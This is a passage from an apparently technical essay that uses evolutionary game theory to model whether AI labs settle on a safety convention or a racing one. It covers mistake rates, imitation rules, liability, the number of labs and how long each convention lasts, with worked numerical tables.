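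None of the three options in the table is ½-dominant. Liability could make full safety ½-dominant, but only if it also applied to labs that followed the partial standard. If courts cut a racer's payoff against safe rivals to 4, as in the liability variant, but left the partial lab's at 8, a lab with half its rivals safe and half racing would earn 5 by being safe and 5.75 by being partial. If the partial lab's payoff also fell, to 6, the partial standard would yield only 4.75, and full safety would be the best reply to any mix in which half the rivals were safe. A ½-dominant option is sure to win, but ½-dominance isn't necessary, since full safety won without it when there was no liability.

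### How the two 1993 models compare

The clearest difference is in what players believe about each other. Blume (1995) points out in *Population Games* that players in the Kandori–Mailath–Rob model expect rivals to keep doing what they are doing now. Young's players form random expectations because their beliefs depend on which past plays they happen to sample. A mistake in adaptive play can also keep influencing others for up to m rounds, even if the player who made it never repeats it.

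Young's model also allows players to have different roles. The Kandori–Mailath–Rob theorem covers only symmetric games, which suit five similar labs. Adaptive play can handle a game between a lab and a regulator, or between a large developer and a small one, where the two sides have different options and different things to lose. Young later used this flexibility to model bargaining over how to split a sum of money. Blume reports that the process in that model selects a generalised form of the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing gains.

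In two-option coordination games, both models favour the risk-dominant convention. The tree method applies to both, since both are Markov chains with rare mistakes. Young notes that Kandori, Mailath and Rob used similar techniques, which all of them took from earlier work by the mathematicians Freidlin and Wentzell. Kandori and Rob later extended the 1993 model to coordination games with more than two options. But Blume observes that the early papers' strongest results are for two-by-two games. In larger games, the selected convention can depend on payoffs that labs never receive in any convention, such as what a partial lab earns while its rivals are fully safe. An analyst applying either model to real labs would have to estimate these payoffs as well.

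## What kinds of mistakes labs make, and how that changes the prediction

Counting mistakes works only if every mistake is about equally likely. Three likely mistakes can occur more often than two unlikely ones, and counting then predicts the wrong convention.

### When the mistake rate depends on the state

Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, let the mistake rate vary with the state of the group and require only that every rate shrinks to zero. They prove that for any stationary distribution of the mistake-free process, some choice of rates brings the long-run distribution as close to it as one likes. For the five labs, suitable rates can therefore produce all-safe, all-racing or any probability mixture of the two. Mistakes narrow down the prediction only if something restricts how their rates vary.

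Suppose that labs whose best reply is racing choose safety by mistake with probability ε = 0.05, but labs whose best reply is safety race by mistake with probability ε² = 0.0025. The odds of a mistake are 1 to 19 towards safety and 1 to 399 towards racing. Leaving all-racing still takes three mistakes and leaving all-safe still takes two, so all-safe is 399²/19³, or about 23, times as likely as all-racing. When both probabilities were 0.05, all-racing was 19 times as likely as all-safe. All five labs are now safe at once 94% of the time, although their payoffs and switching threshold have not changed.

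If mistakes towards racing have probability ε^a, a collapse has probability of order ε^(2a) and a recovery has probability of order ε³, so as ε shrinks, safety prevails when a is above 3/2. Bergin and Lipman find the same cutoff in a large population playing a game whose better convention has a threshold of 60%. With many labs playing the running game, the cutoff is 2, because a recovery takes twice as many mistakes as a collapse. If mistakes towards racing have probability ε², a equals this cutoff, and constant factors determine how the labs divide their time between safety and racing.

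Away from the border, constant factors drop out in the limit, so the standard prediction survives if every mistake rate is a fixed multiple of the same shrinking ε, as Bergin and Lipman point out. But real mistake rates are not vanishingly small, and a fixed multiple can then matter a good deal. If labs err towards safety 5% of the time and towards racing 1% of the time, all-safe is 1.4 times as likely as all-racing, even though the limit favours all-racing. If both mistakes are ten times rarer, all-racing is about eight times as likely as all-safe.

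Bergin and Lipman argue that if mistakes are really experiments, players who already earn the highest payoff in the game have little reason to try anything else, while players stuck in the worse convention may experiment in the hope of escaping it. In the running game, mistakes towards racing would then be rarer, which favours safety. If mistakes are instead errors of calculation, they should be more common in complicated situations, whichever convention those belong to. Bergin and Lipman also mention a result of Blume's in which players experiment less in a state the more often the group has visited it. Early history can then determine the long-run outcome, even though mistakes were supposed to prevent that.

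Bergin and Lipman argue that nobody can rule out any mistake rates without a model of why mistakes happen. They do not claim to know the right rates.

### Mistakes that depend on what they cost

Van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, supply such a model. Players can control their mistakes, but only with effort. Each player chooses a mistake probability ε and pays δ × v(ε) to hold it there, where v rises ever more steeply as ε falls and is infinite at zero. The best choice satisfies

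−v′(ε) = loss/δ

where the loss is what a mistake would cost the player. The left side is the extra effort needed to reduce ε a little further, and the right side is the benefit of doing so, both measured in units of δ. Letting δ shrink to zero makes mistakes rare.

In this model, a lab is less likely to make a mistake the more it would lose by making it. A lab that turns safe by mistake when all the others are racing loses 4, while one that races by mistake when all the others are safe loses 2. Mistakes are therefore rarer in the racing convention, which also takes more of them to overturn. In any symmetric game with two options, mistakes are rarer in the risk-dominant convention, because it is by definition the one where a lone deviator loses more.

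Under logit choice, a rule that economists often use for noisy decisions, the chance of a mistake depends more closely on how much the lab would lose by it. The odds of choosing the better option are exp(loss/η), where η measures the noise, so doubling the loss squares the odds. The table compares three rules in the running five-lab example, each set so that a lab has a 5% chance of racing by mistake when all its rivals are safe. The control-cost column uses v(ε) = ε − ln ε, one of van Damme and Weibull's examples, and assumes that a slip always leads to the other option.

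| Safe rivals (of four) | Better option | Loss from a mistake | Uniform mistakes | Control costs | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | racing | 4 | 5% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| 1 | racing | 2.5 | 5% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| 2 | racing | 1 | 5% | 9.5% | 18.7% |
| 3 | safe | 0.5 | 5% | 17.4% | 32.4% |
| 4 | safe | 2 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| All-racing is more likely than all-safe by a factor of | | | 19 | 95 | about 1,570 |

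The loss column explains why racing wins under all three rules. Leaving all-safe takes two mistakes, with losses of 2 and 0.5, while leaving all-racing takes three, with losses of 4, 2.5 and 1. Each mistake needed to leave all-safe can be paired with one needed to leave all-racing that has a larger loss, with one left over. Racing will therefore be favoured under any rule that treats the two options alike and under which mistakes with larger losses are never more likely.

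That proviso is roughly the condition in *How noise matters* (1994), where Blume shows that the risk-dominant convention is still selected if the noise is symmetric. With non-linear payoffs, he also needs a limit on how lopsided the payoffs are. Symmetry means that the chance of a mistake may depend on how much the lab would lose by making it, but not on whether the lab mistakenly chooses safety or racing. The rates of ε and ε² are not symmetric because a lab that would lose the same amount either way would still choose safety by mistake more often than racing.

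Logit does change one practical conclusion. With uniform mistakes, liability that cut the lone racer's payoff from 8 to 6.5 had no effect. Under logit, with the noise unchanged, the same cut reduces the factor in favour of all-racing from about 1,570 to about 6. The tipping point is still a payoff of 6, but a regulator would see all-racing become less favoured before the payoff fell that far.

Newton (2018), in *Building Stable Conventions*, uses a condition that an analyst can check one lab at a time. For the five labs, it compares a racing lab that has some number of safe rivals with a safe lab that has at least as many racing rivals. If the racing lab is never more likely to switch than the safe lab, the noise is asymmetric towards racing, and a theorem by Peski, on which Newton builds, guarantees that all-racing is stochastically stable. Uniform mistakes, control costs and logit all satisfy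 the condition in the running game. The ε and ε² rates do not, because a racing lab whose rivals all race switches with probability ε, while a safe lab whose rivals are all safe switches with probability only ε².

The labs need not all follow the same rule. Newton proves that the condition still holds when one lab chooses a best reply and another copies successful rivals, provided that each rule satisfies it separately. It also holds when a lab alternates between such rules, or when several labs revise their choices independently at the same time. The prediction therefore doesn't require all labs to err in the same way, but it does require that no lab's errors favor the opposite choice.

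These results answer Bergin and Lipman's objection only for mistakes whose rate depends on the payoff lost by making them. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that van Damme and Weibull's result comes from assuming that players look at payoff losses when they decide how careful to be, not from control costs. A lab that looked at its payoff level instead would behave quite differently, because all-safe has a payoff of 10 and a lab loses 2 by leaving it, while all-racing has a payoff of 4 and a lab loses 4 by leaving it. Slips of execution plausibly depend on the loss from leaving. Experiments by dissatisfied labs plausibly depend on the payoff level, so Bergin and Lipman's objection still applies to them.

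The replies are also weaker when players have different roles. Van Damme and Weibull recover Young's results for such games only if all mistake rates shrink at comparable speeds. In one of their examples, two groups prefer different conventions and only one group makes mistakes. The group that never errs gets its preferred convention, because upsetting that convention takes mistakes by two thirds of the other group, while upsetting the alternative takes mistakes by only one third. In a game between a regulator and a lab, the regulator might get its preferred convention just because it makes fewer mistakes.

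Ille, in *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions*, points out that mistakes may never become rare near the switching point, because there they barely lower a player's payoff. (A logit lab with three safe rivals errs about a third of the time.) If the two conventions are about equally hard to leave, Ille argues, the group can end up hovering around a mixture of them without settling on either. He also finds that if players with more to lose make fewer mistakes and consult more past cases, the standard prediction holds in symmetric games but may fail in others.

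### Deviations that labs intend

A lab that stays cautious during a race may know that it is losing by doing so, and may be trying to start a shift toward safety. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) argue in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* that many conventions have ended this way, because people defied an arrangement when their group would do better under another one. They give the example of segregated seating on buses in the American South.

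The model has two groups, rich and poor, and two possible contracts. Suppose that the unequal contract gives 5 to a rich player and 1 to a poor one, the equal contract gives 3 to each, and players who choose different contracts get nothing. These payoffs come from Young's marriage example, with one form of sole ownership removed. In a game with two roles, the risk-dominant contract has the larger product of payoffs. Here that is the equal contract, with a product of 9 compared with 5 for the unequal one.

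With ordinary mistakes, the easiest way to end the unequal contract is for a quarter of the rich to offer equal terms by accident. Hwang and colleagues find this historically implausible, since the rich lose by the change. In the extreme version of their alternative, players deviate only towards the contract that their own group prefers. Ending the unequal contract then requires five eighths of the poor to deviate, and ending the equal one requires three quarters of the rich to do so. If the groups are the same size, the equal contract still prevails. But if there are more than six poor players for every five rich ones, five eighths of the poor is more people than three quarters of the rich, so the unequal contract prevails although it is risk-dominated. Larger numbers put the poor at a disadvantage because more of them have to defy the convention at around the same time.

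All the labs in the game used as the running example prefer all-safe, so they would deviate intentionally only towards safety, and none would leave all-safe on purpose. Even partial intent could be enough, since the ε and ε² rates describe labs that sometimes race by accident but switch to safety far more readily. The result depends on the labs agreeing about which convention is better. A lab with a large lead might expect to do better in a race than under all-safe, and two labs racing deliberately would be enough to end all-safe.

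Labs might also move together. Newton's framework allows a coalition of players to act as a single agent. In the running game, two labs that leave a race together earn 2.5 each, less than the 4 they had, while three earn 5 each and so gain immediately. Each of the three would then earn 6 by breaking the pact. If the pact is not binding, all the labs still end up safe with probability 2/5, as they do whenever exactly three are safe.

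No coalition gains by leaving all-safe, where every lab earns 10, so coalitions help only safety. They need not be common to have a large effect. If labs make ordinary mistakes 5% of the time and, while all five are racing, three of them form a pact to switch to safety in 1.5% of periods, then a majority of labs is safe about half the time, compared with 5% of the time without pacts. If pacts held until the other labs joined, they could be even rarer and have the same effect. The calculation assumes that labs can verify each other's moves, because otherwise a lab could sign the pact and still race.

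### Labs that differ from one another

An outside observer may record one unusual lab's behavior as a series of mistakes. Suppose one of the five labs is always safe, perhaps because it expects to bear more of the harm from a disaster. The other four play as before and err 5% of the time. Starting or ending a race among them now takes two mistakes, so the four are as likely to be all safe as all racing. If two labs are always safe, the other three are 19 times as likely to be all safe as all racing. A single lab that always races has the opposite effect, making the other four 361 times as likely to be all racing as all safe.

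Each such lab changes the odds by a factor of 19, the same as adding or removing one mistake. This effect depends on the lab's steadiness, because a lab that is safe for a while and then reverts makes one ordinary mistake, which the group usually undoes.

Labs can also differ in their attitude to risk. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replace a player's expected payoff with

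(1/β) × ln E[exp(β × payoff)]

where E is the average over the rivals the player might meet. A positive β gives extra weight to good outcomes (risk-seeking), a negative β gives extra weight to bad ones (risk-averse), and as β approaches zero the formula returns the ordinary average. Labs still make uniform mistakes, or logit ones, but measure them against this adjusted payoff.

When one convention is payoff-dominant and the other has the better worst case, sufficiently risk-seeking players select the payoff-dominant one and sufficiently risk-averse players select the other. In the running example, sufficiently risk-seeking labs end up choosing safety, because it is the riskier option. Its payoff is 10 or 0 depending on what the rival does, while the payoff from racing is 8 or 4.

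The threshold formula puts the changeover at β of about 0.1. A lab at that point is only moderately risk-seeking: it values an even chance of 10 or 0 as highly as a certain 6.2. At β = −0.1, the threshold rises to about 80%. In the five-lab chain, all four rivals must then be safe before a lab follows them into safety, and all-safe becomes about 6,900 times less likely than all-racing.

Risk aversion can also overturn the prediction of safety in the liability variant. A racing lab there earns 4 for certain, so a lab that prefers a sure 4 to an even chance of 10 or 0 will choose safety only if more than half of its rivals do. Liability that cut the lone racer's payoff to 0 would remove this problem, because safety would then pay more when all labs make the same choice and have a worst case no lower than racing's. Mohammadi and colleagues call such an equilibrium super-dominant and prove that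 it is selected whatever the players' attitude to risk. This analysis covers only the risk that rivals race. A lab that enjoys technological gambles might have a higher payoff from racing itself.

When attitudes to risk are mixed, the population may not settle on a single convention. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) divides the population into two groups, one more risk-seeking than the other, with thresholds τ₁ and τ₂ for the payoff-dominant option. If the thresholds differ by more than one half and neither group is too small, the only stochastically stable state is a split in which each group follows a different option. In a large population, this requires the more risk-seeking group's share p to lie between 2τ₁ and 2τ₂ − 1.

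In their example, two players get 4 each if both choose the better option and 2 each if both choose the other. If they choose differently, the player who chose the better option gets 0 and the other gets 3. Risk-seekers make up 30% of the population and have a threshold of about 2%, while the other 70% have a threshold of about 88%. When the risk-seekers choose the better option and everyone else chooses the worse one, the average payoff is 1.97, slightly below the 2 that everyone would get if all chose the worse option. In the running game, by contrast, a split industry would do better on average than one in which every lab races, because racers gain more from having some safe rivals than the safe labs lose.

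According to the same paper, a planner can fix this by making players bolder only if the planner changes enough players and changes each of them by enough. Making a few labs extremely trusting does not make up for leaving the rest unchanged.

### Shocks that hit every lab at once

In the standard models, players err independently. This is implausible for labs, which share investors, suppliers, customers and news. An alarming accident could make every lab more careful in the same week, and a surprising breakthrough could make them all hurry. Hwang and colleagues treat deviations as independent in their model but concede that they are probably correlated in reality.

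A common shock can overturn a convention in one step, no matter how many separate mistakes that would otherwise take. Suppose the five labs in the running game each err independently 5% of the time, and an event makes all of them choose safety in 1% of periods. A majority of the labs is then safe about 71% of the time, up from 5% without the event. Ending a race without a shock still takes three separate mistakes, but a shock usually comes first.

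If common shocks occur in both directions, and independent mistakes are much rarer than shocks in either direction, the share of time labs spend in each convention depends only on how often each kind of shock occurs. The threshold p* then has almost no influence, provided that both conventions remain equilibria. Liability would still help if it made breakthroughs less likely to cause many labs to switch to racing at once, but moving p* from above one half to below it would no longer determine which convention prevails in the long run.

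Smaller correlations matter too. Leaving all-safe takes two mistakes, so a cause of error shared by just two labs can be enough, such as an investor who presses both to release early. If such a cause makes both labs err with a probability of order ε, their errors count as one mistake, and a collapse is much more likely than an analyst would estimate by multiplying the labs' separate error rates.

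### What experiments show about mistakes

Laboratory subjects make some mistakes more often than others. Hwang and colleagues report two experiments with coordination games, both published in 2016. In Lim and Neary's experiment, 2.25% of subjects departed from the best reply when it was also the option they preferred, and 20.85%, about nine times as many, did so when it was the less preferred option. Mäs and Nax found that 96% of decisions were best replies to the current situation, so the overall mistake rate was close to the 5% used for the five labs. Deviations depended on how much payoff the subject lost by deviating, and they were significantly rarer when the best reply was the subject's preferred option.

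With Lim and Neary's mistake rates and safety as the preferred option, labs in the five-lab chain race by mistake 2.25% of the time when safety is the best reply, and choose safety by mistake 20.85% of the time when racing is the best reply. All-safe is then about 34 times as likely as all-racing. The kind of asymmetry Bergin and Lipman considered is therefore well within the range of human behavior and large enough to reverse the prediction.

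It would be rash to apply that figure to labs, because a company that may lose its market position can't deviate a fifth of the time, as student subjects can when the stakes are small. The subjects' motives are also hard to identify. In many coordination games, including Hwang and colleagues' contract game, players who fail to coordinate get nothing, so a player gives up a larger payoff by leaving the preferred convention than by leaving the other one. A subject who avoids mistakes that would lose more will therefore behave much like one who deviates to reach a better convention.

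In the running game, those two motives lead to different predictions. Every lab prefers the all-safe convention, but a lab loses only 2 by deviating from it alone, compared with 4 by deviating alone from all-racing. Labs will therefore spend most of their time racing if they mainly avoid larger losses, and most of it being safe if they mainly deviate towards the convention they prefer. Separating the motives would take an experiment with payoffs like these, in which a lab loses less by deviating alone from the better convention.

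## Copying successful rivals instead of choosing the best reply

To choose its best reply, a lab has to work out what it would earn from an option it is not using. A lab that copies only has to see which rivals did well and do what they did. The two rules can lead to different choices. For example, a lone racer among the five labs earns more than the safe labs but would earn even more by returning to safety.

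Copying successful rivals is not enough on its own to make safety, the better convention, prevail. In the Kandori–Mailath–Rob model, players already switch to the option that earns more, and racing still prevails in a large population. The outcome can change when labs are matched with rivals at random.

### Lucky meetings

Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, pair players at random each period. The option with the higher average payoff in that period then gains players. As mistakes become rarer, this process selects the payoff-dominant convention.

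Suppose that an even number of labs, N, face the payoffs of the running game and all switch at the same time to the option that earned more. If one lab plays safe by mistake while the rest race, it earns 0 and nobody copies it. If two labs play safe by mistake, they meet each other with probability 1/(N − 1). If they do meet, they earn 10 each while every other lab earns 4, so the whole industry switches to safety. This switch requires only two mistakes and one chance meeting, however many labs there are.

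Suppose all N labs are safe and j of them switch to racing by mistake. The racers do best if each meets a safe lab and earns 8. The j safe labs they meet then earn 0 and the other safe labs earn 10, so the safe labs average 10(N − 2j)/(N − j). This average is below 8 once j exceeds N/6. The number of mistakes needed to start a race therefore grows with the number of labs, while the number needed to end one stays at two.

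| Number of labs | Mistakes to end a race | Mistakes to start one | Prevails as mistakes become rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | racing |
| 8 or 10 | 2 | 2 | neither alone |
| 12, 14 or 16 | 2 | 3 | safety |
| 100 | 2 | 17 | safety |

Six labs are a borderline case because a lone racer's payoff of 8 equals the safe labs' average. If labs keep their strategies after a tie, the racer can keep racing until a second lab races by mistake. Racing then still prevails, because the two mistakes needed to end a race must happen at the same time.

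With eight or ten labs, the industry spends some time in each convention, but more of it racing. Two safe labs have to meet each other to succeed, while two racers only have to avoid each other, which is N − 2 times as likely. Eight labs therefore race 6/7 of the time, and ten labs race 8/9 of it. Safety gains as the industry grows, even if mistakes are fairly common. For example, 20 labs that each err 5% of the time settle on safety in about 69% of periods.

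Miękisz, in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, gives the general condition for small groups. Write a for what a safe lab earns against a safe rival, b for what it earns against a racing one, and c for what a racer earns against a safe rival. One racer is enough to end all-safe, and racing prevails, if

N < (2a − b − c)/(a − c)

The right-hand side is 6 in the running game and grows without limit as c approaches a. If a lone racer earned 9.9 instead of 8, racing would prevail in any group of up to 100 labs, even though all-safe would still be a strict equilibrium. Liability has the opposite effect. If it cut the lone racer's payoff to 4, safety would prevail in any group of six or more labs.

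### Two limits that do not commute

In this model, one unrepresentative draw can convert an entire industry, because everyone copies at once after a single meeting. Miękisz also analyses a version in which only one lab revises at a time. If the mistake rate is low but fixed and the population is large enough, nearly everyone plays the risk-dominant option. A lucky meeting now converts only one lab, so safety would need a long run of luck. Luck is also rarer in a large population, where each option's average payoff stays close to its expected value given the current mix of players.

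The amount of evidence that labs gather before they revise has a similar effect. Suppose that 20 labs play ten rounds with random partners between revisions. Two safe labs in a racing industry earn more than their rivals only if they meet in at least five of the ten rounds, which has a chance of about 1 in 12,000, compared with 1 in 19 for a single round. With endless rounds, luck averages out, and safe labs earn more only if at least 15 labs are safe at once.

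Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2009), in *Random matching in adaptive dynamics*, use this to explain why Robson and Vega-Redondo disagree with Kandori, Mailath and Rob. If the number of rounds is fixed and the mistake rate shrinks to zero, a lucky draw eventually becomes far more likely than 15 simultaneous mistakes, however unlikely the draw is, and the payoff-dominant convention prevails. If the mistake rate is fixed and the number of rounds grows, the draw eventually becomes less likely than the mistakes, and the risk-dominant convention prevails. The prediction therefore depends on which limit the analyst takes first.

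Real labs make some mistakes and play a limited number of rounds, so the outcome depends on how the small chance of a mistake compares with the small chance that luck determines which strategy looks more successful. A lab that reconsidered its strategy after every major release would be judging from few rounds, so luck would matter more. A lab that waited for several years of results would be closer to the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob.

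The conflict also depends on players responding abruptly, so that an option that earns slightly less is certain to lose players. Ellison and colleagues prove that if players respond smoothly to payoff differences, and so sometimes copy a rival doing slightly worse, both orders of limits lead to the same prediction.

### Pairwise imitation and fixation

Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, study a smooth rule of this kind, which several models of the AI race also use. Chance picks two players, and the first copies the second with probability

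1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff difference))

where the difference is the second player's payoff minus the first's. The number β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0, a lab copies with probability one half whatever its rival earns. If the rival earns 4 more, the probability is 60% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 1. This is the logit formula again, but it compares what two labs earn, whereas a logit lab compares its own two options.

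A lab cannot copy an option that nobody is using, so imitation without mistakes always ends with every lab making the same choice. The fixation probability is the chance that one lab's new strategy is copied until every lab uses it. If payoffs made no difference, this probability would be 1/N for N labs, or 20% for five.

In the running game, racers earn on average 5 more than safe labs when one lab is safe, 3.5 more when two are, 2 more when three are and 0.5 more when four are. At each mix of racers and safe labs, the odds that the next change is towards racing are exp(β × the racers' advantage). Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, show that the ratio of the two fixation probabilities is the product of these odds. The advantages add up to 11, so a lone racer is exp(11β) times as likely to take over a safe industry as a lone safe lab is to take over a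 racing one. At β = 0.1, the probabilities are about 28% for the lone racer and 9% for the lone safe lab.

The long-run shares are simpler to calculate if mistakes are so rare that each deviation either spreads to every lab or disappears before the next occurs. All labs then make the same choice nearly all the time, and the industry moves from one convention to the other at a rate equal to the mistake rate multiplied by the deviation's fixation probability. Ellison and colleagues credit this method to Fudenberg and Imhof, who showed that it works for any number of options. With two options, the share of time the industry spends safe is the fixation probability of a single safe lab divided by the sum of the fixation probabilities of a single safe lab and a single racing lab. For five labs at β = 0.1, that share is 25%.

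For N labs, the ratio in favour of racing is exp(β(N + 6)) in the running game. Under the liability variant, the ratio in favour of safety is exp(β(N − 6)). The table gives the share of time that labs are safe at β = 0.1.

| Number of labs | Running game | Liability variant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 48% |
| 20 | 7% | 80% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 99% |

As the population grows, the risk-dominant convention wins in both games. Traulsen and Hauert find that this holds for large populations at any intensity of selection. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen's condition in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (2008) implies that it also holds when mistakes are not rare, provided that mistakes in both directions are equally likely.

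A convention can prevail in the long run even if a lone pioneer is unlikely to spread it. A pioneer whose choice made no difference to its payoff would have a 1/N chance of winning over the industry. When β is very small and the population is large, a pioneer of a new option has a better chance than this only if the option's threshold is below one third. Under the liability variant, the threshold for safety is 0.4, so a lone safe lab's chance is below 1/N. Safety still prevails because a lone racer is even less likely to win over the industry.

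### Noise inside the learning rule

In Binmore and Samuelson's *Muddling Through* (1994), a player occasionally compares its recent payoff, which includes a random element, with a fixed aspiration. If the payoff falls short, the player abandons its current option and copies someone chosen at random, with a small chance of a mistake. A player may therefore abandon a good option after bad luck or keep a bad one.

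This noise can carry a group out of a convention once a single mistake has introduced the alternative. Binmore and Samuelson give an example with 100 players, a mistake rate of 0.001, and a risk-dominant option that becomes the best reply when 33 opponents use it. The expected wait is about 300,000 in their model and about 1.7 × 10⁷² in the Kandori–Mailath–Rob model.

The selected convention can differ as well. Suppose a lab's chance of giving up its option is proportional to how far its payoff falls short of 11. The table lists these shortfalls for the five labs in the running game.

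| Safe rivals (of four) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall of a safe lab | 11 | 8.5 | 6 | 3.5 | 1 | 1,963.5 |
| Shortfall of a racing lab | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2,520 |

In Binmore and Samuelson's model, the long-run odds of all-safe against all-racing are the second product divided by the first. All-safe is therefore about 1.3 times as likely as all-racing, even though racing is risk-dominant. The size of each shortfall matters because the group leaves a convention one dissatisfied lab at a time. Labs in all-safe earn 10, so they rarely become dissatisfied.

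A small change in the benchmark can reverse the result. If it is 12 instead of 11, labs in all-safe give up more readily, and all-racing becomes slightly more likely than all-safe. The condition for safety is even stricter in large populations, where safety prevails only if a lab earning 10 gives up less than about 1.5% as often as one earning 0.

Payoff levels matter under this rule, but not under best reply with uniform mistakes. With a benchmark of 12, adding 1 to whatever a lab earns against a safe rival makes all-safe 1.4 times as likely as all-racing. So a benefit that labs get from their rivals' caution can sustain the safety convention by keeping them content, even though a racing lab would get it too.

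Copying can also start from a rival's success. Sandholm's *Revision Protocols, Orders of Limits, and Stochastic Stability* compares two copying rules. Under the first, a player looks at a random rival and copies it with a probability that rises with the rival's payoff. Under the second, the probability falls with the player's own payoff, so dissatisfied players copy more. Both rules produce the same average movement over a limited period, but in the very long run they can select opposite conventions. In the paper's example, a coordination game with a threshold of one half, copying success selects the worse convention and copying out of dissatisfaction selects the better one. The same split occurs in the running game with many labs if those earning 10 are almost never dissatisfied.

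Average movement depends on the difference between the rates of switching in each direction, while long-run shares depend on their ratio. If labs leave safety at a rate of 1% and leave racing at 3%, the difference is 2 percentage points and the ratio is 3. If the rates are 21% and 23%, the difference is still 2 points but the ratio is only about 1.1.

Binmore and Samuelson find that in games with two strict equilibria, their model gives the same result whether the population grows large before or after mistakes become rare. The order matters when the only equilibrium is a mixture. Suppose that a lone safe lab did well by serving cautious customers, and a lone racer did well among safe labs. If the population grew large before mistakes became rare, the industry would stay near a mix of the two. If mistakes became rare first, one option would eventually die out by accident, and nobody would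 be left to copy it. The industry would then be uniform almost all the time, even though any one lab would do better by switching. Sandholm shows that adding one player committed to each option is enough to make the two limits agree, because both options then remain available to copy.

### What labs can see of one another

Labs can see a lot about their rivals' revenue, customers and release dates, but they cannot easily see which accidents a rival avoided or how close a racing rival came to one. The payoffs in the running game include each lab's exposure to disaster, but a lab that copies its rivals can respond only to the part of those payoffs it sees.

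Suppose a racer's payoff already subtracts an expected accident loss of 4, but this loss is invisible until an accident happens. A lone racer then appears to earn 12, and a racer among racers 8. Labs that know their own risks still have two conventions, with a threshold of 2/3. To labs that copy by revenue, racing looks better whether a rival is safe or racing, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Under pairwise imitation with five labs and β = 0.1, these labs spend 6% of the time safe, down from 25%. Under random pairing, one racer is now enough to end the all-safe state in an industry of any size, so safety loses its advantage in large industries.

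Liability has the same weakness if courts impose it only after an accident. A lab that works out its best reply will count the expected penalty before it races, but a lab that copies will see only a racer earning 8, not the expected penalty that reduces the true payoff to 4. A yearly insurance premium that rose when a lab dropped its safety practices, and that rivals could see, would affect both kinds of lab.

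Labs may be better described as reconsidering their strategy when dissatisfied than as simply copying successful rivals, since a lab knows about its own near misses. If near misses make racing labs more likely to reconsider, they help safety. But the aspiration level in Binmore and Samuelson's model is fixed, whereas a lab's investors may compare it with whichever rival is growing fastest. A lab earning 10 in a safe industry could then become dissatisfied as soon as one racer reported higher revenue, and the industry would lose the contentment that keeps every lab choosing safety.

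Labs probably mix these rules, copying a rival's release schedule but analysing a serious hazard themselves. A mixture of rules satisfies Newton's condition if every rule in it does. Pairwise imitation satisfies it in the five-lab running game because racers earn more at every mix of racing and safe labs. Adding such imitators to labs that choose best replies therefore leaves racing stochastically stable. The dissatisfaction rule with a benchmark of 11 does not satisfy the condition, because a racing lab with one safe rival is more likely to switch than a safe lab with one racing rival. Which convention prevails can therefore depend on whether labs mainly copy the leader or mainly react to their own disappointments. The two behaviours look so similar over short periods that a few years of data on who switched would not easily separate them.

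## The number of labs and the time a convention lasts

When labs choose best replies, err equally often in both directions and revise one at a time, adding labs to the running game strengthens the hold of racing. It also lengthens the time that either convention lasts. (Labs that copy lucky rivals can behave differently, with safety gaining as their number grows.)

### More labs, more mistakes

With two labs, each has only one rival, so the share of safe rivals is either zero or one, and the exact threshold of 2/3 makes no difference. One mistake can overturn either convention, and the labs spend equal time in each. As labs are added, the number of mistakes needed to overturn one convention diverges from the number needed to overturn the other. The last column is for a mistake rate of 5%.

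| Number of labs | Mistakes to end all-safe | Mistakes to end all-racing | All-racing is more likely than all-safe by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 19 |
| 11 | 4 | 7 | about 6,900 |
| 50 | 17 | 33 | about 3 × 10²⁰ |

The factor is 19 raised to the difference between the two counts, where 19 is the odds against a mistake. That difference grows by roughly one for every three labs added, so a small advantage for racing among five labs becomes overwhelming among fifty.

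The growth is uneven in small groups. A sixth lab raises the number of mistakes needed to end a race from three to four, while two are still enough to start one, so all-racing becomes 361 times as likely as all-safe. Group size also has an uneven effect in the liability variant, which keeps a majority of five labs safe 95% of the time. If two of the five merged, each of the remaining four would choose safety only if at least two of its three rivals did. Two mistakes would then overturn either convention, so the labs would spend equal time in each, although safe would still be risk-dominant.

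With two labs, the tie between all-safe and all-racing depends on mistakes being equally likely in both. If the labs instead follow a logit rule and err 5% of the time when the rival is safe, they err only 0.3% of the time when the rival races, because they would lose twice as much by erring then. All-racing is then 19 times as likely as all-safe, even though a single mistake is enough to end either convention.

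### How long each convention lasts

Suppose all five labs are safe and the mistake rate is 5%. The average number of revisions before a majority is racing is the sum of three waits:

- **From five safe labs to four.** Each revision has a 5% chance of being a mistake, so the wait is 20 revisions.
- **From four to three.** The next revision takes the group down to three with probability 4/5 × 0.05, or 0.04, and back up to five with probability 1/5 × 0.95, or 0.19. Every return to five costs another 20 revisions, so the wait is (1 + 0.19 × 20)/0.04, or 120.
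- **From three to two.** The group moves down with probability 0.57 and up with probability 0.38, and every return to four costs another 120 revisions. The wait is (1 + 0.38 × 120)/0.57, or about 82.

The total is about 222 revisions. Starting from all-racing, the first two waits are again 20 and 120. The third is much longer, because moving from two safe labs to three requires another mistake, which has probability 3/5 × 0.05, or 0.03. That wait is (1 + 0.38 × 120)/0.03, or about 1,553 revisions, and the total is about 1,690.

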